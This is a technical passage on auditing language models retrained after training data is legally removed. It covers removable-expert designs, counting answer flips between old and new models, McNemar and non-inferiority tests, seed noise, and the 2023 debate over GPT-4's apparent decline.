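Comparing the full model with the public model gives a rough idea of what would happen if all seven owners withdrew.

| Task | All eight experts | Public model only | Loss |
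|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.5 | 8.2 | 40.3 |
| Programming | 17.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 |
| Writing poems | 62.2 | 47.8 | 14.4 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 46.4 | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| Scientific literature | 54.3 | 48.1 | 6.2 |
| College admission tests (AGIEval) | 45.1 | 39.9 | 5.2 |
| Writing news | 80.7 | 76.0 | 4.7 |
| Harder exams (MMLU-Pro) | 30.9 | 26.2 | 4.7 |
| Exams (MMLU) | 60.4 | 55.9 | 4.5 |
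| Nine multiple-choice tests | 70.8 | 68.7 | 2.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.8 | 58.8 | 1.0 |
| Average | 52.4 | 42.4 | 10.0 |

The average loss was 10 points, but individual losses ranged from 1 to 40. Withdrawing the mathematics model alone would probably cause most of the loss in mathematics, since it scored 53.1 on its own and none of the other six models scored above 14. The score for writing news fell only a little, even though the public text excluded articles that a classifier had labelled as news. This may be because other web pages teach much the same style. The test involved writing articles, so it doesn't measure how many facts about the news the model lost.

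These figures probably overstate the effect of the data, because the full model is also larger and had more training. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time, compared with 7 billion in the public model. A fairer comparison would replace the seven experts with others trained on more public text.

The design can also lower performance. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 46.3 with the same training compute and half the data, but 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute. So a developer who can afford the larger training run may give up a few points to make data removable.

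Deleting an expert removes only what that expert learned. If a blog in the public text had copied a newspaper's articles, the model could still have learned from the copies. The router may also keep a faint trace of the owners' data, because Shi's team improved the final model by tuning the router on public documents chosen with a classifier trained on that data. The version without this tuning, which scored 51.3 on average, is the safer choice for a strict legal removal.

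Later work shows how such traces can arise. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a system that can also drop experts but averages their shared parameters. The paper recommends one averaging method when removal must be perfect and another when it need not be. It reports the effect of removal as perplexity, which doesn't show which skills suffered. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers moved hazardous knowledge into removable experts and found that deleting them left general ability almost unchanged. But matching the strongest unlearning methods required some light unlearning after the deletion, so some of the knowledge had presumably stayed elsewhere in the model.

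### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | What it misses | Uneven losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Under 0.1% of a large run for six small models | Rare facts, hard mathematics, effects that appear only in large models | Shows them for common skills |
| Restoring data late | 6% to 10% of a run, plus a clean starting model | Most of the text, if the removed set is large | Shows them where the restored text matches a test |
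| Influence estimates | About one training pass over the removed set for each saved version | Duplicate documents, groups of related documents, changes in scores | Ranks questions by risk |
| Unlearning | A short fine-tuning run, plus a search for good settings | The difference between lost data and damage from the method | Blurs them by harming other subjects |
| Removable experts | Almost nothing at withdrawal, but only if the developer planned for it | Copies in other parts, and how an ordinary model would combine the data | Shows them by owner and task |

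For most existing models, removable experts are no longer an option, and a suitable clean model may not exist. The developer can still count the remaining documents on each subject and, for broader skills, compare small models trained with and without the removed data. If 80% of the documents on a rare disease are removed but there is no measured loss in the small models, the developer should check whether the one trained on the full collection could answer the questions about the disease. If it couldn't, the document count is the better evidence.

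## Testing the retrained model against the old one

Once the retrained model exists, the developer no longer has to rely on estimates of the loss. An auditor can give both models the same questions and count where their answers differ. A sound comparison takes seven steps:

1. Keep the old model, or record its answers before the developer retires it.
2. Train the new model with the same budget and post-training as the old one, or train an extra model as a control.
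3. Search the remaining training text for copies of the removed documents.
4. Build slices from the topics, formats, languages and publishers in the removed set, and add some slices that the removal should not affect.
5. Decide how large a loss is acceptable in each slice before seeing any scores.
6. Test both models and count the changes in each direction.
7. Report the result for every slice.

### Records and controls

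An overall score doesn't show which questions the old model got right, so the developer should save every answer along with the exact prompt, the settings and the probability of each option. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the searchable documents change. The developer looks for new factual errors or weaker refusals and ignores harmless changes of wording.

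*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that works this way for text classifiers. It stores the test set with a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and it saves each version's answers for later comparisons. In a preliminary trial on four versions of a model, one of them retrained, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. A hash would also be useful after a legal removal, because it lets an outsider check that nobody dropped questions the new model answers badly. The developer should also keep the test away from the team that trains the new model.

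The right comparison depends on the purpose of the audit. To show users what they lost, the auditor should compare the two products as sold. If a court wants to know what the data was worth, the two models should have the same design, number of training tokens and post-training. A developer that has improved its methods since the old model would need to train a control model on the remaining text using the old methods.

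Slices that the removal should not affect give a partial check when no control exists:

excess loss = loss on an affected slice − loss on unaffected slices

If the retrained model's scores fall by 10 points in medicine and 6 points in unrelated subjects, something other than the missing medical text probably caused much of the drop in medicine. This comparison can mislead if the old model also learned a broad skill from the removed text, because losing that skill would lower scores in the unrelated subjects too.

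### Confirming the removal and choosing the slices

Before testing, the auditor should check that the documents are gone from the new training text. A search for exact wording, like the one Fan and colleagues used, misses translations and summaries. Whether those must also be removed is a legal question, but the auditor needs to know about them because the model is expected to lose less if they remain.

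Prompting the retrained model with the opening of a removed article is a weaker check. In the opt-out experiment, the longest match between a model's output and the original article was 92% as long for the model trained without the opted-out sites as for the model trained with them. Some overlap comes from common phrases and from copies left in the training data, so a short match doesn't prove that the removal failed.

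Fan and colleagues also sorted their documents with WebOrganizer, a classifier that labels each page by its topic and, separately, by its format, such as a news article or a personal blog. An auditor can use labels like these to calculate, for each group,

removed share = documents removed / documents before the removal

and write the most questions for the groups with the largest shares. Format deserves its own slices because some of the clearest losses in the opt-out experiment concerned facts from tables and lists. For each large publisher, the auditor should add questions about facts that few of the remaining documents state.

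### Counting flips in both directions

A negative flip is a question that the old model got right and the retrained model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If b is the number of negative flips, c the number of positive flips and N the number of questions, then

negative flip rate = b / N

loss = (b − c) / N

Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the rate this way for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Sheng and Lu instead divide b by the number of questions the old model got right, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). If the old model got 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new model gets 60 of those wrong, the rate is 6% by the first definition and 8.6% by the second, so anyone reporting the rate has to state which definition they used.

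The loss can be close to zero while both kinds of flip are common. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both on HellaSwag in the same way. Accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, so about 10.44% must have been positive flips. A customer who had checked which cases the old model got right would have found that the new model got many of them wrong.

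Large improvements don't prevent negative flips either. Sheng and Lu studied six updates to openly available models, and the updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. In their main comparisons, the old models solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in HumanEval, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

For summaries and other free text, an auditor can count how many answers score lower with the retrained model. When Echterhoff and colleagues scored dialogue summaries by their word overlap with a reference, the average rose slightly from Llama 1 to Llama 2, yet 49% of individual scores fell. Many of these drops may have been too small for a reader to notice, so the auditor should decide in advance how large a drop must be to count. Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where one wrong answer replaces another, because users may have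 learned to work around the old mistake.

### A medical regression behind an unchanged average

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether chance could explain an uneven split between negative and positive flips. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good at this kind of question, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

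(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, with 60 flips each way. Accuracy has not changed, and the statistic is zero. But among the 100 medical questions, the auditor counts 14 negative flips and 4 positive ones. The medical score has fallen by 10 percentage points, and the statistic is 10²/18, or about 5.6. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, is about 0.018. The formula is only approximate with so few flips, and counting the possible coin tosses exactly gives a p-value of 0.031.

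Without the saved answers, the auditor would know only that the medical score had fallen from 60% to 50%, and would have to treat the two results as separate samples of 100 questions each. The p-value would then be about 0.15, and the drop would look like chance.

Testing many slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the auditor tests 20 independent slices at a threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a regression. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The medical drop is not significant at that threshold. With the same proportions of flips, the slice would need about 165 questions for the drop to be significant.

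Even 165 questions would be too few to plan on. If 14% of medical questions really flip one way and 4% the other, the counts will vary from sample to sample, so a test on 165 would detect the drop only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 270 questions.

An auditor who expects the model to get worse at medicine can also divide the threshold unevenly. They might reserve 0.04 for the medical slice and split the remaining 0.01 among the other 19 slices. The 100 medical questions would then be enough by either calculation. The division is fair only if the auditor chooses it before seeing the scores, which is one reason to base the slices on the removed set.

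### Flips that happen without any removal

Two models trained on identical data can still disagree on many questions. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of all the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%, even though no training data had been removed.

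Language models show the same pattern. For *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), researchers assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used the same collection of text but different random seeds. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa:

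kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Larger models probably agree more often, but a developer should expect some customers to notice changes after any retraining.

A second retrained model with a different seed shows how many flips to expect from chance:

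excess flips = flips between old and retrained − flips between the two retrained models

If the old and retrained models differ on 12% of questions, and two models retrained on the same remaining data differ on 11%, the missing data probably explains little of the 12%. McNemar's test doesn't require subtracting the 11%, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out.

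Restarting the software or grouping requests differently can flip some answers without a second training run. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond these. An auditor who still has the old model can measure the flips that occur without retraining by running it twice on the same questions.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain why random disturbances leave accuracy almost unchanged. They compressed models by storing the weights less precisely, which changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points on seven tests but flipped up to 13.6% of the answers. A multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones, which favors negative flips, but models also tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap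 in probability between the best and second-best options averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One form of compression changed 5% of the model's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to roughly balance the losses.

Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated among the old model's less confident answers. A negative flip on these tests is therefore more informative if the old model had been confident. The relationship between confidence and flips was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for programming, so an auditor can't save time by testing only the questions the old model answered with low confidence.

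Flips can be harmful even when they balance out. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the compressed models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversations. Multiple-choice accuracy may not reflect this damage, so an audit should also test the model's free writing.

### Noise between questions and between training runs

McNemar's test accounts for the choice of questions. A low p-value is evidence that this retrained model is worse than this old model on similar questions. It doesn't show that the removal was responsible, because another training run on the same data might have scored differently. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) warns that repeated runs have the reverse problem. They hold the questions fixed, so small differences between runs don't show that a gap between two models is real. A removal audit should report uncertainty from the questions separately from variation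 between training seeds, as *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) does.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how much scores vary between seeds by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The table shows how large the score difference between two such models must be before seed noise becomes an unlikely explanation, alongside the changes in the opt-out experiment.

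| Test | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap that two seeds would exceed 5% of the time | Change after removing opted-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.87 | 2.4 | −1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 0.39 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Social IQA | 0.51 | 1.4 | +1.1 |

All four changes are small enough to be seed noise. The comparison is rough because Fan and colleagues' models were smaller, and Madaan's team kept the order of the training text fixed, which probably makes that team's figures too low.

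Most developers can't afford to train a large model several times. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) suggest scoring the versions of a model saved near the end of a single run. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models with different seeds or data orders and found that tests with unstable scores between saved versions also had unstable scores between runs. On ARC-Challenge, scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of one model. The team calculated that nine versions are enough to estimate this noise reasonably well. Averaging the versions' scores removes some of the noise, but the average will still be low if the whole run went badly. This happened in two of the 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias*. Both had sudden spikes in prediction error during training, so the auditor should ask for the training log to check for them.

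Changing the measure can help more than adding questions. Heineman and colleagues compared accuracy with the probability a model gives to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. For each measure, they divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within a training run. For one-billion-parameter models on the programming test MBPP, this ratio was 2.0 for accuracy and 41.8 for the probability measure. An auditor could use the probability measure to look for early signs of a loss and still report accuracy, since users care whether the program works.

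The question format also matters. Madaan's models scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. They scored 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers. Only the second format could have revealed a loss in these models.

Heineman's team also improved MMLU's ratio by keeping only 16 of its subjects. This is sensible for choosing between training methods but risky in an audit, because the discarded subjects might include one where removing the data made the model worse.

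### Re-analysing the opt-out result

In the opt-out experiment, the ten-test average rose only because the Winogrande score went from 52.2% to 57.5%. A significance test can show how likely a rise of that size would be by chance.

The standard Winogrande test has 1,267 questions, so the rise amounts to about 67 more right answers. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of

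√(0.522 · 0.478 / 1,267 + 0.575 · 0.425 / 1,267) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. The rise is 2.7 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. That looks convincing for a single test, but with ten tests the threshold falls to 0.005, and the result narrowly misses it.

McNemar's test could change the conclusion. The statistic would be 67² divided by the number of questions that flipped, meaning that only one of the two models answered them correctly. That number can't be worked out from the two scores. The rise would pass the corrected threshold if fewer than about 570 questions flipped. If the models' correct answers were unrelated, about 630 would flip and the rise would not pass. If 380 flipped, the p-value would be about 0.0006. Anyone with a table of each model's answers could settle this in minutes.

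Passing would not show that removing websites makes a model better at resolving pronouns, because each score comes from a single training run. If Winogrande scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds (the highest figure in *DataDecide*), two runs on the same data would differ by at least 5.3 points about 6% of the time. One such gap across ten tests would not be surprising.

There is some evidence of a real difference, since 57.5% is well above guessing and 52.2% is not clearly above it. The third model, trained without the opted-out sites or the other news publishers, scored 55.2%, three points above the model trained on everything, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Until someone repeats both runs with several seeds, the rise is unconfirmed and is a poor reason to conclude that the removal did no harm.

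### Showing that a loss is small

A developer's report of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the retrained model is as good as the old one, because a small test can produce that result even after serious damage. Suppose the auditor writes 50 questions about a town whose newspaper withdrew its archive and finds six negative flips and two positive ones, a net loss of 8 points. Eight coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time, so the difference is not significant, but the true loss could be as much as 17 points.

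A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the retrained model. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable loss. The model passes only if the results make a loss that large unlikely:

(b − c)/N + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N < tolerance

The left side is the upper limit of the loss, with 95% confidence. Applied to the earlier example of 1,000 questions, it gives:

| Slice | Questions | Negative flips | Positive flips | Loss (points) | Upper limit (points) |
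|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 100 | 14 | 4 | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| All others | 900 | 46 | 56 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, the retrained model passes on the test as a whole but not on the medical questions. McNemar's test, corrected for 20 slices, had not confirmed a medical regression either, so the verdict on medicine is "undecided", and the auditor should write more medical questions. A developer who reported only the corrected McNemar result could have presented the same data as a pass.

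The same calculation limits what the opt-out experiment can show. The ARC-Challenge score fell by 1.3 points on fewer than 1,200 questions. Without the individual answers, the upper limit on the loss is about 4.5 points, so this result alone can't rule out a loss of 4 points, even if the average gap is close to zero.

Tolerances should reflect the harm that a wrong answer could do. A developer might accept a 5-point loss on film trivia but only 1 point on drug doses. Strict tolerances need many more questions. If the retrained model is truly as good as the old one and 12% of questions flip, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly:

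| Tolerance (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 3 | 820 |
| 2 | 1,860 |
| 1 | 7,400 |

If the model has to pass every slice, the auditor doesn't need to lower the threshold for each test, because one bad slice is enough to fail the model. But a sound model may fail by chance. With 20 independent slices and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% at a 3-point tolerance would take about 2,060 questions per slice.

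Few audits of a rare subject will have that many questions. An auditor can require that many for the most important slices and label each of the others "regression", "within tolerance" or "undecided". For a small town's history, there may not be 300 good questions, and "undecided" may be the only label the evidence supports.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A model can fail a question because it no longer knows how to answer it, or because it responds differently to the prompt. Researchers argued over this distinction in 2023, after reports that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each model whether numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6%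 to 76.2%.

GPT-4's answers had also shrunk from an average of 638 characters to about 4. The June version skipped the reasoning and almost always answered that the number was not prime. When the researchers left out the instruction to reason, the two versions were much closer in accuracy, at 59.6% and 51.0%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that they found the March version of the model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The decline disappeared on 500 numbers that were not prime. In later slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour on certain prompts.

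Their criticism of the one-sided test was right, but the revised study addresses part of it. Half of its 1,000 numbers were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, far below the March version's 84%. With this prompt, the March version could do something useful that the June version did not. These scores don't show whether the June version still could with a different prompt. Zou himself told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

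Each test should have a balanced set of right answers, so that a change in guessing habits doesn't look like a change in skill. The auditor should also test the retrained model with both customers' existing prompts and prompts adapted to the new model. If only the old prompts fail, the developer can probably fix the problem through post-training or better instructions. If every reasonable prompt fails on the removed subject, lost knowledge is more likely. Saved answers from the old model are a poor substitute for the model itself, because they don't show how it would respond to a new prompt.

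After a legal removal, there is also less reason than there was with GPT-4 to assume that only the model's behaviour has changed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that chatbots get their capabilities from pretraining, which developers don't repeat because it is so expensive. A retrained model goes through pretraining again with less data, so an auditor has to consider from the start that it may have lost capabilities.

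Changes in behaviour matter to customers even when the model's abilities are intact. The developer Simon Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the GPT-4 dispute, since nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes without explanation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of Claude models in which database and login functions stayed stable between versions, but tasks that required a particular data format often broke. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one test the next day, although the model's name had not changed. The auditor should therefore test both models on the same day where possible, and record the date.

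### Repairs that would undo the removal

Some standard ways to reduce negative flips are unsuitable after a legal removal because they train the new model to imitate the old one. The new model can then pick up what the old one learned from the removed documents. Yan and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, with extra weight on the images the old one had got right, and cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no change in accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues used a similar method for language models and reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

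Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in their clearest success, but it requires keeping the old model in service, which a removal order or settlement may forbid.

Yan's team also reduced flips by averaging the outputs of several models. When the old and new systems were both groups of models, the negative flip rate fell to 1.7%. A developer could average several retrained models without using the old one, though in Yan's experiment the group had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model. Averaging can smooth out random differences between training runs, but it can't restore a fact missing from all of the models' training data. To restore it, the developer needs a licence or another lawful source, and then needs to retest the same slice with fresh questions.
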